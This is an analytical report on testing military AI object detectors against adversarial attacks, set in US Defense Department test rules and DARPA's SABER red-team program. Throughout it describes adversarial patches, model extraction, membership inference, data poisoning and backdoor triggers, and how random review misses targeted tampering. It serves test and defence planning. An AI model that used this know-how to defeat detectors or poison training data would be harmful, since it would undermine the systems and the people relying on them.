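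Printed patches have been more successful at hiding people at short range. For *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), researchers attached a patch on A4 paper to a pedestrian's chest and filmed from 20 meters down to zero. The detector reliably found the person when the sheet was blank but failed when the sheet carried the patch. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. The patch was most effective at 1 to 1.5 meters and from straight ahead.

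Distance generally weakens these attacks. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), which used 540 frames from a phone camera, a detector's accuracy score recovered from 60 to 85 percent as the distance increased to 9 meters. Brighter light also weakened the attack, and two defenses effectively removed the patch. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) also reports that patches become less effective with distance, but with large spikes in effectiveness in some cases. A patch that fails at 5 and 15 meters might therefore work at 10. These experiments are more relevant to a guard robot or a checkpoint camera than to a drone hundreds of meters up.

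Some researchers have tried to make adversarial patterns look like military camouflage. *VFACamou* (2026) reports that its clothing patterns significantly reduced detection in experiments aimed at drone surveillance. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) uses a fixed camouflage palette but explicitly makes no claim that its patterns would hide anyone in the physical world.

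An enemy may not need an optimized pattern. NIST describes a study of a commercial system that detects fake websites, in which researchers found 100 evasive examples among 4,600 that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple techniques such as cropping and blurring. A tank crew might similarly use mud or a net.

### Questioning and copying the model

During inference, when the trained model is in use, an attacker can learn about the model by submitting pictures and seeing its answers. The Defense Department calls this interrogation. For example, an enemy could capture a drone and show it pictures in a laboratory.

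An attacker may try to copy the model, which is called model extraction. Research cited by NIST found that an attacker generally cannot recover an exact copy of a model by querying it. But the attacker can use the answers to train a substitute that behaves similarly, then use the substitute to design an evasion attack. Physical access to the drone allows other methods. For example, researchers have recovered simple models by measuring the electromagnetic signals a computer gives off as it runs them.

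The enemy might also want to know which vehicles the drone has learned to recognize. Models usually have a lower loss on pictures from their training data than on new ones. An attacker can use this difference to guess whether a particular picture was in the training set, a method called membership inference. If pictures of its newest missile launcher seem to be missing from the training set, the enemy might move that launcher in the open.

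An energy-latency attack uses inputs that make the model take more time or use more energy. Suppose a field full of cheap decoys slowed the drone's processing from five pictures per second to one every two seconds. Each answer might still be correct, but the missile battery could receive a tank's position too late.

A scan might find that outsiders can query the model without a password, but it would not show how much they could learn from the answers or whether they could get the same information from a captured drone.

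The Defense Department's manual requires testing for "extraction" but defines it as using AI to retrieve information from data, which describes a normal use of AI as much as an attack. A program that followed this definition literally could overlook that an enemy might copy its model.

### The operator's display and the next training run

An intruder in the drone's ground station could delete the box around a tank after the model had correctly drawn it. This is an ordinary cyberattack on the display. Testers who checked only the model's accuracy would miss it, but a scan has a reasonable chance of finding the software flaw that makes it possible.

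The display can also help defeat an evasion attack. Operators who see the picture as well as the boxes may notice a tank with a strange decal on its roof. *VFACamou* tries to prevent this with patterns meant to deceive people as well as detectors. If the drone sends only a list of coordinates, the attacker does not need to deceive the operators.

After the mission, the program may add the drone's pictures to its training data. The enemy can then influence the next version of the model by choosing what to park in the drone's view. Attackers have exploited other systems that keep learning from new data. NIST describes campaigns in which attackers sent millions of emails to try to poison Gmail's spam filter. In another case, people submitted many variants of a piece of ransomware to a shared malware service, causing the service to misclassify that ransomware family.

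A drone whose images are checked and labeled by people before its model is updated is less exposed to harmful data than a service that updates automatically. But a labeler who correctly marks every tank might still not notice that all of them have a blue tarpaulin. The Defense Department requires programs to have a strategy for limiting the harm that field data can do to a model. An ordinary vulnerability scan would contribute little to that strategy.

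### Attacks that need a break-in and attacks that do not

NIST classifies attackers partly by what they control, such as the training data, the model or its inputs. It leaves attacks on the surrounding computers to traditional cybersecurity. Testers also need to know how an attacker would gain control, because that determines where an attack can begin.

An outsider would normally need to break into a computer, or recruit an insider, to change stored labels, training code, the weights file or the operator's display. Ordinary security measures, such as good passwords and software updates, therefore help protect the model. A red team could use its usual methods to get in.

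Other attacks do not require breaking into the program's network. An enemy can put a decal on a tank, park decoys under a drone's flight path or study a drone that has crashed. A compromised supplier can deliver poisoned images or a tampered pretrained model through a legitimate account. Network defenders would have no intrusion to detect, and a test that begins with a stolen password would not cover these attacks.

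To use a backdoor, an attacker usually has to influence the training, perhaps through a supplier, and later make sure that the trigger, such as a fuel can on a tank, appears in front of the sensor. The trigger has no effect on a model without the backdoor.

An enemy can also combine a network attack with a physical one. It might steal the weights file from a contractor two years before a war and use it to design a better decal. The drone's network defenders could then see no sign of an attack on the day of the mission, even if they were watching closely.

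## Whether attacks on models count as cyber testing or as performance testing

When a printed pattern hides a tank from the example drone, testers have to decide whether to classify the failure as a successful cyberattack on the drone's software or as the sensor's inability to detect a camouflaged target. The Pentagon's rules give some support to both answers. The choice affects who carries out the attack, when they do it and what the Director's office reports about the weapon.

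### Where the rules put these attacks

The Defense Department's manual on AI-enabled systems discusses attacks on models in several places. Its general principles list robustness against adversarial inputs as a measure of model performance, alongside accuracy, precision and recall. Precision is the share of reported tanks that are tanks, and recall is the share of real tanks that the drone reports. A tester who read only this passage might treat hostile patterns much like fog, as another condition that lowers the model's score.

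In operational tests, evaluators also have to consider security, safety, and interpretability when they judge effectiveness and suitability. The department defines security partly as resistance to intentional, unauthorized acts meant to cause harm, and gives reducing vulnerabilities in "contested cyberspace" as its example. A security weakness can therefore count against the drone's effectiveness.

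The firmest requirement, in the rules for live fire testing, covers poisoning, interrogation, evasion, extraction and "counter-AI techniques". The department does not define the last term or specify whether a certified red team has to carry out any of these attacks.

Plans for operational and live fire tests must also account for conditions that could push a weapon outside its expected limits. The department's examples are data poisoning, whether "inadvertent or malicious", and hallucinations, which are nonsensical or unfounded model outputs. Planners therefore have to consider sabotage alongside ordinary mistakes.

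These provisions are compatible because evaluators can use one test for several judgments. But a program could measure the detector's robustness in a laboratory, report it as a performance figure, and assume that it had accounted for enemy attacks.

The department's other rules do not settle the question. *DoD Manual 5000.99* (2024), on survivability and lethality, lists physical, cyber, electromagnetic, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, plus a category for other threats that includes "AI-based threats". That phrase probably refers to enemy weapons that use AI, not to attacks on American models, but the department does not define it. Data poisoning appears in a separate table of evolving attack surfaces, between computer-aided manufacturing and commercial clouds. The Director's 2025 guidebook on operational cyber testing addresses AI in only one checklist question.

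### Three views of the same attack

On the cyber view, an enemy who makes a model fail has manipulated software or data, so cyber testers should handle the attack. The Defense Department's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), from its Chief Information Officer, lends some support to this view by applying the department's cybersecurity risk rules to AI systems. So does the department's manual on cyber developmental testing, which covers poisoning and model extraction. A practical argument for this view is that cyber testers already ask how an enemy would get access, which performance testers may never ask.

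On the effectiveness view, deceiving a detector is a new form of camouflage and decoy, which armies have long used. A drone that cannot find a disguised tank has failed at its job, whatever weakness the disguise exploits. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) gives the Department of the Air Force related advice. Testers would uncover both attacks and environmental conditions that degrade performance, while cyber defenses would deny enemies access to the data and to the model's outputs. This division of labor is sensible, but someone still has to test whether the cyber defenses work.

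On the survivability view, evaluators consider all hostile acts together, whatever their route. The live fire rules for AI imply this view, and the survivability manual gives a method for applying it: for each threat, evaluators examine whether the enemy can engage the system, what damage follows and how well the system and its users recover. OPTEVFOR also treats its cyber testing as an evaluation of survivability. All these offices imply their positions through how they organize the work, so the dispute is easier to see in their guidance than in open argument.

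The cyber view can be checked against the official definitions. The Defense Department defines cyberspace as interdependent networks of information technology and the data in them, including "embedded processors and controllers". A cyberspace attack is "actions taken in cyberspace" that noticeably degrade, disrupt or destroy something there, or manipulation that leads to denial in the physical world. Whether an act counts as a cyberspace attack therefore depends on where the enemy acts as well as on the result.

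### A printed pattern on a vehicle

The drone's onboard computer contains an embedded processor, so the detector's error occurs in cyberspace. The enemy acts outside cyberspace, when a soldier fixes a printed sheet to the roof of a tank. On a plain reading, this is not a cyberspace attack. It also falls outside OPTEVFOR's definition of a cyber deficiency, because the soldier has no foothold in the drone or its networks.

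The reporting rules fit just as badly. For each cyber action, the department requires testers to report details such as the time on the keyboard, the network addresses, the port and the attacker's privilege level. A soldier who uses tape to fool a model has none of these details to report.

Someone who favors the cyber view could reply that radio attacks already count as cyberattacks. The department tells evaluators to look for cyberspace attacks "in and through" the electromagnetic spectrum, and red teams have disrupted missions by transmitting harmful data to antennas. Harmful data that enters through a camera could arguably count for the same reason.

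The best reason to treat a printed pattern differently from a radio signal is that a data receiver decodes messages, while a camera records whatever is in front of it. The distinction blurs if the drone reads printed codes on the ground, because a malformed code that crashed its software would deliver data much as a radio signal does. But a pattern that makes a tank look like a shed is closer to camouflage. It is not an electromagnetic attack either, since the official definition requires the enemy to attack with electromagnetic energy, directed energy or antiradiation weapons. Dazzling the camera with a laser would qualify, but displaying a printed pattern that merely reflects sunlight would not.

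The effectiveness view handles this case well, provided testers do not hide the attack in an average. For example, the detector might find 95 percent of ordinary tanks but only 35 percent of tanks with the pattern. If 2 percent of the tanks in a test carry it, the overall detection rate is:

0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.35 = 0.938

The overall rate of about 94 percent looks almost normal. But an enemy who knew the pattern worked would put it on every tank, and the drone would then find 35 percent of them. Evaluators need to report the two rates separately.

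The printed pattern fits poorly under survivability because the drone flies home undamaged. The survivability manual treats signature control and decoys mainly as ways for an American system to avoid attack. Hiding by the enemy falls under lethality, where evaluators must report how far the enemy's signature management could reduce a weapon's effects. The pattern would therefore be a lethality problem if a missile used its own detector to find the tank. If a drone only reports positions, the pattern fits more naturally under effectiveness.

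### A tainted training set from a contractor

Whether tainting a training set counts as a cyber attack depends on how the enemy does it. An intruder who breaks into the contractor's server and changes labels is acting in cyberspace, and so is a dishonest employee who mislabels pictures through a legitimate account. Both attacks fit the official definition, even if the harm comes years later, because the manipulation leads to denial in the physical world when the missile battery does not fire.

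But the blue tarpaulin trick would corrupt the data without any action in cyberspace. If the rule gave the red team only cyberspace attacks, the team would test one cause of the fault and not the other.

The department's definition of supply chain risk fits the contractor case better. It covers the danger that an enemy will "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into an item or otherwise subvert its design or production. The survivability manual directs planners to include supply chain testing in contracts, which can give testers access to a contractor's facilities and to suppliers' software development environments.

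Cyber testers are best placed to find out whether an enemy could reach the contractor's data, but they may not be able to tell how corrupted data affected the detector. Ordinary accuracy tests may also miss a backdoor. The National Academies suggest that testers simulate a backdoor attack that makes the model fail, then check whether a monitor detects the deviation. Even if nobody has found a real backdoor, this test helps show whether the monitor could catch one that other tests missed.

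Survivability also covers recovery. If the program discovers the tainted data during a deployment, it needs to know whether it has a clean earlier model, how long a replacement would take and what the missile battery could do in the meantime. Neither a break-in test nor an accuracy score would provide this information, so survivability is the most useful heading for the case as a whole.

### Stolen weights used to design an attack

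An enemy might copy the detector's weights from a contractor and use them to design a better pattern. The theft happens in cyberspace but causes no denial, because the contractor still has the file and the drone works as before. Using the pattern does cause denial, but the enemy applies it outside cyberspace. Neither action alone meets the definition of a cyberspace attack, even though the enemy planned them together.

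The theft can still count as cyber testing, because stealing data is one of the goals that OPTEVFOR's planners can give a red team. The live fire requirement to test "extraction" may not cover the theft, because the department's odd definition of the term does not clearly include copying a file of weights.

Splitting the case between two teams could make both results look reassuring. The red team might report that it copied a file but caused no mission effect. Performance testers might then try patterns they designed without the weights and find that few work.

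Suppose, for illustration, that those patterns hide 5 percent of the tanks the drone would otherwise find, and that patterns designed with the weights hide 40 percent. Stealing the weights would then let the enemy hide another 35 percent of those tanks. Evaluators can learn this only if they give the pattern designers a copy of the weights and separately establish how hard the weights would be to steal. Survivability planning must already cover coordinated attacks, which gives evaluators some basis for connecting the two results.

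### How developmental testers divide the work

Developmental testers have divided testing for the same attacks among several activities. The Defense Department's AI guidebook includes checking for data poisoning in dataset verification, along with checking that the labels are correct and the format is suitable. A summary table lists poisoning in the same row as unwanted bias, under "statistics". These checks may catch crude tampering but miss targeted poisoning.

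The guidebook treats robustness as a matter of performance and risk. It notes that some specialists use the word to mean that small changes in the input have little effect, while others mean that the worst performance is still acceptable. The difference matters for the printed pattern because a large pattern is more than a small change to the picture of a tank. A detector could pass a test with slightly altered pixels and still miss the tank when the pattern is present.

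The department suggests finding the worst cases through "sequential red-teaming", in which the result of each test guides the next one. Standard test designs can miss these cases because they sample selected conditions and assume that performance changes smoothly between them, while a machine-learning model may fail suddenly at a point that nobody sampled. Automated tools can search for these failures, but they need an accredited simulation. Despite its name, sequential red-teaming is a performance test, and the people who run it may not know how to break into networks.

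The guidebook left AI-specific cyber risks to version 3.0 of the department's cyber developmental guidebook, which came out four months later, in June 2025, according to a briefing from CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information center. A separate guidebook for autonomous weapons, the Defense Department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), lists data security and "black-box" AI components, whose workings testers cannot readily inspect, among the challenges.

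The Chief Digital and AI Office issues department-wide guidance on testing AI, and its Responsible AI Toolkit tracks whether projects follow five ethical principles, including reliability. The department's definition of "reliable" covers safety, security and effectiveness, so a detector that can be fooled by a pattern falls short of the same principle as one that fails in rain. Operational testers must consider the five principles when they judge effectiveness and suitability. The office's framework therefore tends to support treating attacks on models as tests of effectiveness, but the 2024 testing manuals do not make the office responsible for supplying an attack team or approving test plans.

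### What the choice decides

The table shows the likely consequences of each classification. The rules allow overlap, so a program could combine them.

| Decision | Cyber testing | Effectiveness testing | Survivability testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | A red team | Operational testers, with people who can make patterns and decoys | Different specialists for different threats |
| Which intelligence defines the threat | Reports on foreign cyber operations | Reports on enemy vehicles, camouflage and tactics | Reports on every relevant threat, including combined attacks |
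| When it happens | Cooperative assessment, then a mission with a working unit | Mainly during missions in the operational test | From early component tests through missions |
| Which verdict changes first | Survivability | Effectiveness | Survivability, or lethality if the enemy is protecting a target |

Certified red teams are scarce, and waiting months for one to put a printed pattern on a truck would be wasteful. The department requires National Security Agency certification for red teams that test its information networks, and a pattern on a test range does not touch those networks. But giving the whole problem to performance testers would also be a mistake, because they might assume that an enemy has the model's weights without anyone checking whether it could get them.

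Intelligence analysts may also have to answer unfamiliar questions, such as whether the enemy could obtain a model similar to the weapon's, print a pattern that fools it and survives rain, and put that pattern on hundreds of vehicles. The survivability working group asks intelligence organizations for help with threat analyses and with criteria for accrediting imitation threats. Without such help, testers might reject a weapon because of a pattern that no army could use, or approve it after testing it against an ineffective one.

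The program pays for attacks on models however they are classified, but the classification can affect whether anyone requests the money. The survivability manual directs program managers to provide for red teams, certified electromagnetic teams and test articles that testers can destroy, but its list of resources has no separate entry for people who attack models. The AI manual requires AI experts in the group that plans the tests, but this does not provide a team to carry out the attacks. The government might also have to pay to train a new detector if the contract makes the developer responsible only for flaws in its network security.

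Timing matters most for poisoned data, because the model is already trained by the time of the adversarial assessment. Testers would start earlier if they looked for poisoning as part of a dataset check, but could start too late if they treated it only as a cyberattack on the fielded drone. They can wait to test a pattern until they have the drone's real camera and software, although early tests would give developers more time to respond.

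Whether a failure counts against effectiveness or as a cyber finding may matter most. The Director's report before full production must cover effectiveness and suitability, so a detector's failure on effectiveness bears directly on it. The public is also more likely to hear about such a failure than about a cyber finding, which may appear only in a classified report, as it did for the MH-139A helicopter.

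A survivability failure can still lower the effectiveness verdict, because the department requires evaluators to assess how survivability affects the mission. This makes the live fire rules the best basis for demanding the tests, even though they don't work well for labeling every result. A pattern that keeps the drone from detecting a tank makes the drone less effective, whether the enemy designed the pattern with stolen weights or found it by luck. If the enemy also got into the contractor's server, evaluators should count that against survivability.

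## Running the two assessments on a machine-learning component

If the example drone's program decides to attack the drone's object detector in both assessments, the testers will need material that does not exist for an ordinary weapon. The company that trained the model may own much of it.

### What the testers need from the developer

The Defense Department's manual on testing AI-enabled systems requires the program manager to give testers access to the training data, the model's technical specifications and the metadata (facts about the data, such as where and when a camera took each picture). The manager must also make the trained model and the necessary data rights available to the group planning the tests.

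The test strategy has to include two kinds of summary document. A data card describes where a dataset came from, how people collected and labeled it, and what it is for. A model card gives the model's intended use, its limits and its measured performance in different conditions. The drone's data card might show that nine in ten training pictures came from one desert range in summer, which would give a red team an obvious place to start. Testers still have to check a card's description against the data.

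The manual distinguishes four kinds of dataset:

- *Training data* teach the model. Testers may not use them to judge how it would perform in operations.
- *Validation data* come from the same population, and developers use them to adjust the model's settings.
- *Test data* measure the finished model. Developers and testers share them so that both evaluate it consistently.
- *Independent test data* stay with the testers, who may not show them to the developers. No item may also appear in the other three sets.

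The independent data must represent real operations and include both familiar and unfamiliar examples. Any overlap with the training data could inflate the model's score. Suppose 200 of 1,000 supposedly new pictures were in the drone's training set, and the detector is right on 99 percent of those but only 80 percent of the others. It would score 83.8 percent, even though its accuracy on new pictures is 80 percent.

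Tampering can also go unnoticed if the same source supplies both sets, because a trick like the blue tarpaulins would then affect both. Testers would be wise to get at least some of their pictures from a separate source, although the manual does not explicitly require them to.

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, as the drone's detector did. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature.

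### Why the contract has to secure access early

The manual directs test organizations to work with the program manager on contract terms covering access to the developer's computing environment, training and validation data, trained weights and training methods. The manual binds only the Defense Department's own organizations, so a company has to provide this access only if its contract requires it. If the program first asks for the training data two years after signing, the company can refuse or charge a high price, and it may already have deleted the early versions.

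Companies have good reason to be careful with their training data, which can be worth more than the model. The Defense Department's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a page from its developmental test office, describes working with contractors to streamline testing while protecting their intellectual property. One possible compromise is for testers to examine the data on the company's premises without taking a copy.

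Early access also lets testers see how the model changed. The Defense Department's guidebook on developmental testing of AI recommends involving testers from the start, because developers keep refining a model and each round needs evaluation. Testers who see only the final dataset might not learn that someone replaced 3,000 pictures a month earlier.

Without the developer's material, testers can still show the finished drone their own pictures, put printed patterns on real vehicles, probe the detector as an outsider would, attack the ground station and watch the crew. They cannot search the training pictures for tampering, confirm that their own pictures were not among them or calculate the strongest attack from the model's weights. If the drone does well, they have evidence that it can resist an enemy without a copy of the model, but much less evidence that it can resist an enemy that has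 stolen one.

### Which steps are official

No public official document describes step by step how to run a cooperative and an adversarial assessment on a model. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation to prospective contractors, Bastian (2025) listed the Pentagon's cyber test phases alongside possible AI versions and found that no AI version of either assessment existed. Nathaniel Bastian manages the SABER program at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research.

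The procedure below therefore combines the AI manual's requirements with inferences from how testers attack other systems.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Test the model on data withheld from its developers | Required by the AI manual |
| Include poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction in live fire testing | Required by the AI manual |
| Consider the effects of compressing or converting the model | Required by the AI manual, where applicable |
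| Evaluate whether users recognize and react to unexpected behavior | Required by the AI manual |
| State in the test plan when and how often models are trained | Required by the AI manual |
| Inspect the data stores and training computers during the cooperative assessment | Inferred from the general cyber procedure |
| Give the red team a copy of the weights | Inferred from the practice of supplying passwords |
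| Combine physical and network attacks in one mission | Inferred from the general cyber procedure |
| Time the return of a trustworthy model | Inferred from the requirement to measure recovery |

### The cooperative assessment

Testers would start by finding out which model is on the drone. They can compare the checksum of the installed file with that of the approved release. If the drone is running version 3.2 but every laboratory report describes version 3.4, the reports provide little information about the drone being tested.

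Testers would then follow the data pipeline, the chain of systems that collects, labels, stores and delivers the pictures. Ordinary cyber methods work well here. Testers can look for labelers who share an account, storage that too many people can change, or outdated software on the training computer. For each weakness, they should also check whether anyone could later tell that an intruder had used it.

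The training data need a separate inspection. A random check can detect broad tampering but will probably miss a small, targeted attack. Suppose an enemy has altered 250 of 100,000 training pictures, and reviewers check 1,000 at random. The chance that the sample contains at least one altered picture is about 92 percent. If reviewers recognize only half of the altered pictures they see, their chance of catching at least one falls to about 71 percent. If the enemy altered only 20 pictures, the chance that the sample contains any of them is 18 percent.

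Testers can measure the reviewers' skill by hiding altered pictures in an isolated copy of the dataset. If the reviewers find only 12 of the 40 altered pictures in their sample, the program's routine inspection misses most tampering of that type. The team can also train a model on the altered copy to find out whether the undetected pictures would have done any harm.

Testers could measure how much stolen weights would help an enemy by having one laboratory group attack the detector with access to its weights and another with access only to its outputs. Both groups should record how many images they submit, because an attack that takes 50,000 submissions may be impractical for an enemy who has captured one damaged drone.

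Testers then put the most promising patterns on real vehicles and film them with the drone's own camera. Other vehicles should carry a plain panel of the same size for comparison. Testers also need to vary the altitude, angle and light, because a pattern may work only at noon from 25 meters, and the red team should know that before it plans a mission around it.

If the program then retrains the detector to resist one pattern, the detector's output on unrelated pictures may also change, so the testers would have to repeat the normal performance tests as well as the attack.

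### The adversarial assessment

For the adversarial assessment, testers return the detector to a working unit while network defenders monitor the ground station and any links it has to the training systems.

The red team could put patterns on half of the tanks and plain panels on the rest, assigning them at random so that difficult terrain does not affect one group more. The crew should not know that the patterns matter. During the same mission, the team could also break into the ground station and delay the video. The crew would then have less time to notice a tank that the detector missed, and the two attacks together might do more harm than either alone.

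To simulate poisoning, testers could load a model with a known backdoor onto a test drone and place the trigger on some vehicles. Like a white card, this would test how the crew and any monitoring software respond, but not whether an enemy could have poisoned the model.

For each tank, testers would record whether the detector reported it, whether an operator found it anyway, how long that took and what happened next. They should also track who receives any complaint. An operator who notices that the detector keeps missing obvious tanks may report a technical fault to the maintenance contractor, and the network defenders, who see no intruder, might never hear about it.

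That suggests recording two detection times. One ends when the crew realizes the detector is unreliable, and the other when somebody realizes an enemy is responsible. The crew can protect the mission as soon as it stops relying on the detector, even if it thinks the camera is broken. The defenders need to know the correct cause to look for the same attack on other drones.

The crew might respond by watching the raw video themselves. If they can then cover only a third of the usual area, the tanks they miss in the other two-thirds are also part of the harm.

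### A worked example: the detector and its operators

The numbers in this example are invented. A drone's detector finds 180 of 200 tanks in normal conditions and 110 of 200 when the tanks carry a printed pattern. Its detection rate falls from 0.90 to 0.55.

Operators also watch the video and catch half of the tanks that the detector misses. If *m* is the detector's success rate and *c* is the share of its misses that operators catch, the team's detection rate is:

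*m* + (1 − *m*) × *c*

Without the attack, the team detects 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95 of the tanks. Under attack, it detects 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.775. The pattern lowers the detector's detection rate by 35 percentage points but the team's by only 17.5.

The effect on the mission is different again, because the drone still has to relay each position and the battery has to hit the tank. With the figures from the earlier relay example, 0.95 for timely delivery and 0.90 for a successful engagement, the mission's chance of success falls from 0.81 to 0.66. A commander could not tell from the detector's 45 percent failure rate alone how many tanks would escape, or how many would have escaped anyway.

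Overtrust could make the attack much more damaging. After weeks with a detector that is usually right, operators may stop looking carefully at the video. If they catch only a tenth of the detector's misses, the team detects 0.91 of the tanks normally and 0.595 under attack. The loss from the attack almost doubles to 31.5 percentage points, but the normal result hardly changes, so a test without an attack would give little warning of the problem.

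Suspicious operators could have the opposite effect. If they notice the strange patterns and start catching 80 percent of the misses, the team would still detect 91 percent of the tanks during the attack. Testers therefore need to measure *c* separately with and without the attack. Operators may be good at spotting a tank with a strange panel on its roof but bad at spotting one under trees, which the detector might miss even without an attack.

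Delay can also lower the mission's chance of success. If operators took longer than the detector, so that the battery hit only 60 percent of the tanks they found, that chance would fall from 0.80 to 0.60, a larger loss than in the first calculation.

The operators' contribution is also hard to measure precisely. In normal conditions the detector misses only 20 tanks, and the operators catch 10 of them. If those 20 cases are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of misses that operators catch is about 27 to 73 percent. To measure this share more precisely, testers may have to include more tanks that are hard to detect and report those results separately.

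### Two training runs, two models

Developers can train a model twice on the same data and get different results, because training usually involves random choices, such as the starting values and the order of the examples. The AI manual requires test planning and analysis to consider this.

Variation between training runs makes poisoning experiments easy to misread. Suppose five detectors trained on clean data find 174, 178, 180, 183 and 185 of the 200 tanks, and one trained on altered data finds 175. The altered data may have had no effect, since one of the detectors trained on clean data did worse. Testers would need to train several detectors on each dataset and compare the two groups. They should do the same with targeted attacks, because a backdoor may work in one training run and fail in the next.

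This can be expensive for a large model. A program that can afford only one run on altered data should report the result as a demonstration of what could happen, not as an estimate of how often it would happen.

### Updates that outdate the test

The developmental test office writes that evolving AI systems make fixed test configurations "a thing of the past" and that testing must continue after fielding. If the drone gets a new detector every month and the test report takes three months, then by the time a commander reads the report, the drone will be running a detector that the testers have not attacked.

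The AI manual requires programs to decide in advance which changes will trigger more testing. The test strategy must include a plan for monitoring changes in the design or the environment, and must list the measures that testers will need to re-evaluate as sensors, data and threats change.

Testers could save the pictures from earlier attacks and run them through each new detector automatically. A sudden rise in misses would be a good reason to repeat the field test. Fewer misses would be weaker evidence of safety, because the old patterns exploited the old detector and an enemy could design new ones. Testers would still have to attack the new version from scratch from time to time.

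### Tampering that leaves no alarm

A soldier who tapes a pattern to a roof leaves no trace in the network logs, and a label that a labeler deliberately gets wrong looks like any other label.

The manual requires testers to enable timely detection of data drift, which is a change over time in the data reaching a model. Detecting drift may help reveal an attack. If the drone usually reports 12 tanks an hour and now reports seven, software could raise an alarm. But the cause might be fog, a different road or an enemy that has withdrawn its tanks. An attack that hides only one tank an hour might never be noticed.

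Investigators would also need the right records. A drone that sends only coordinates may leave no picture of the tank it missed. During the assessment, testers could ask the defenders to reconstruct one known attack from the records the unit normally keeps, such as stored video, the model's version and its confidence scores. If the defenders can't reconstruct it with the red team's help, they are unlikely to be able to reconstruct a real attack.

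### Getting back to a model people can trust

Under the manual, testers should support ways of returning a fielded system to an earlier version or a safer mode when its performance becomes a problem. But the earlier version may not be safe. Suppose the drone's program office released detectors in February, April and June, then learned in July that someone had altered the training data in March. Replacing the June detector with the April one would restore a detector that was also trained on the altered data.

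The February version predates the tampering, but it may not recognize a missile launcher that the enemy introduced in May. The unit might load that version within an hour but wait six weeks for the program to clean the data, train a new detector and test it. Evaluators should record both times, because the first shows how soon the crew can resume a limited mission and the second shows how long the unit must manage without its full capability.

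If investigators cannot date the tampering, they cannot be sure that February predates it. Programs that keep dated copies of their datasets, training code and models have a better chance of working out when it happened, so the assessment should include an attempt to rebuild an old model from those copies.

### The AI test hub

Researchers working for the Director's office have begun building infrastructure for testing models. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024) describes an "AI/ML Test Hub". The center, a partnership of universities, developed the hub with industry and other government organizations so that testers can assess AI capabilities quickly and consistently.

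The center also carried out six general studies. One examined which factors most affect a model's performance, and another examined how testers could combine evidence from simulations and tests of differing realism. Two more covered optical sensors and electronic warfare systems that use AI. The researchers built a tool to help testers choose test sets that cover a given range of conditions, which could help them assemble the drone's withheld pictures.

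The summary reports no attack on a model and describes no test with a military crew. The hub may make the laboratory part of a cooperative assessment easier, but it provides no public evidence that testers have run either assessment on a machine-learning component.

### SABER's attempt to build an AI red team

SABER comes closer to an adversarial assessment. DARPA's *SABER*, the program's web page, calls the operational security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems "largely unknown", because researchers have usually tested attacks in conditions they controlled. The program aims to build a model AI red team and a process that the rest of the Defense Department could adopt. (The Army's separate effort to test its AI against realistic threats has a similar purpose.)

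DARPA's solicitation, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), describes the plan. Companies develop attack techniques, and one company combines them into a toolkit. The techniques may be physical, such as printed patterns, or may use cyberattack, electronic warfare or methods aimed directly at models. A government team, which may include national laboratories and research centers, plans the exercises and carries out the attacks. Other research groups supply the systems under attack.

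The program has two nine-month exercises, each with four week-long experiments. In the first, the red team tries to reduce the average speed of a self-driving ground vehicle on its way to a goal. In the second, it tries to make drones fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. Average speed and mission failure both measure what the system achieves, so they are closer to a mission effect than a detector's error rate is.

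A physical attack on such a vehicle does not have to hide anything. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes research in which black-and-white stripes interfered with software that estimates distance from camera images. A vehicle that misjudged the distance to an obstacle might swerve or crash.

SABER's solicitation promised the red team no passwords, weights or preinstalled backdoors before an attack. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) later said that the experiments would compare several levels of access, from full knowledge of the model to almost none. The results could help evaluators judge how much a stolen model would help an enemy. The organizers also planned to test poisoned data pipelines, but would not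 guarantee that a system's owners would retrain on the poisoned data.

SABER excludes hacking the vehicle's steering directly, because the attack has to work through an AI component. It also excludes improving the defenses, although the red team will share what it learns with the systems' owners. SABER's measure of success includes the decisions of a human supervisor, but its published plan has no measure for how quickly a unit restores a trustworthy model.

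DARPA scores the red team with this formula:

effectiveness = 1 / (*a* × *P* + *b* × *T* + *c* × *C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1, and the weights *a*, *b* and *c* add to 1. DARPA wants the score to rise 40 percent above its starting value by the fourth experiment.

A higher score does not necessarily mean a more harmful attack. Suppose the weights are equal and the first experiment gives *P* = 0.6, *T* = 0.8 and *C* = 0.7. The score is 1/0.7, or about 1.43. If the team later cuts *T* to 0.5 and *C* to 0.4, the score rises to 2.0 and meets the 40 percent target, but the vehicle still travels at 60 percent of its normal speed. Cheaper attacks matter because more enemies could afford them, but readers would still need all three figures to interpret the result.

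DARPA awarded at least two contracts on February 1, 2026. BAE Systems received $3.9 million, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), a copy of the official notice. Lockheed Martin received $4.7 million, according to BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a contract-tracking page. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

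If the 24-month schedule began with the February awards, the red team should have held its first three experiments on the ground vehicle in June, August and November 2026. The drone exercise would start in March 2027. No results appear to be public as of December 2026, and outsiders may have to wait a long time for them because participants need a security clearance and DARPA has to approve any publication.

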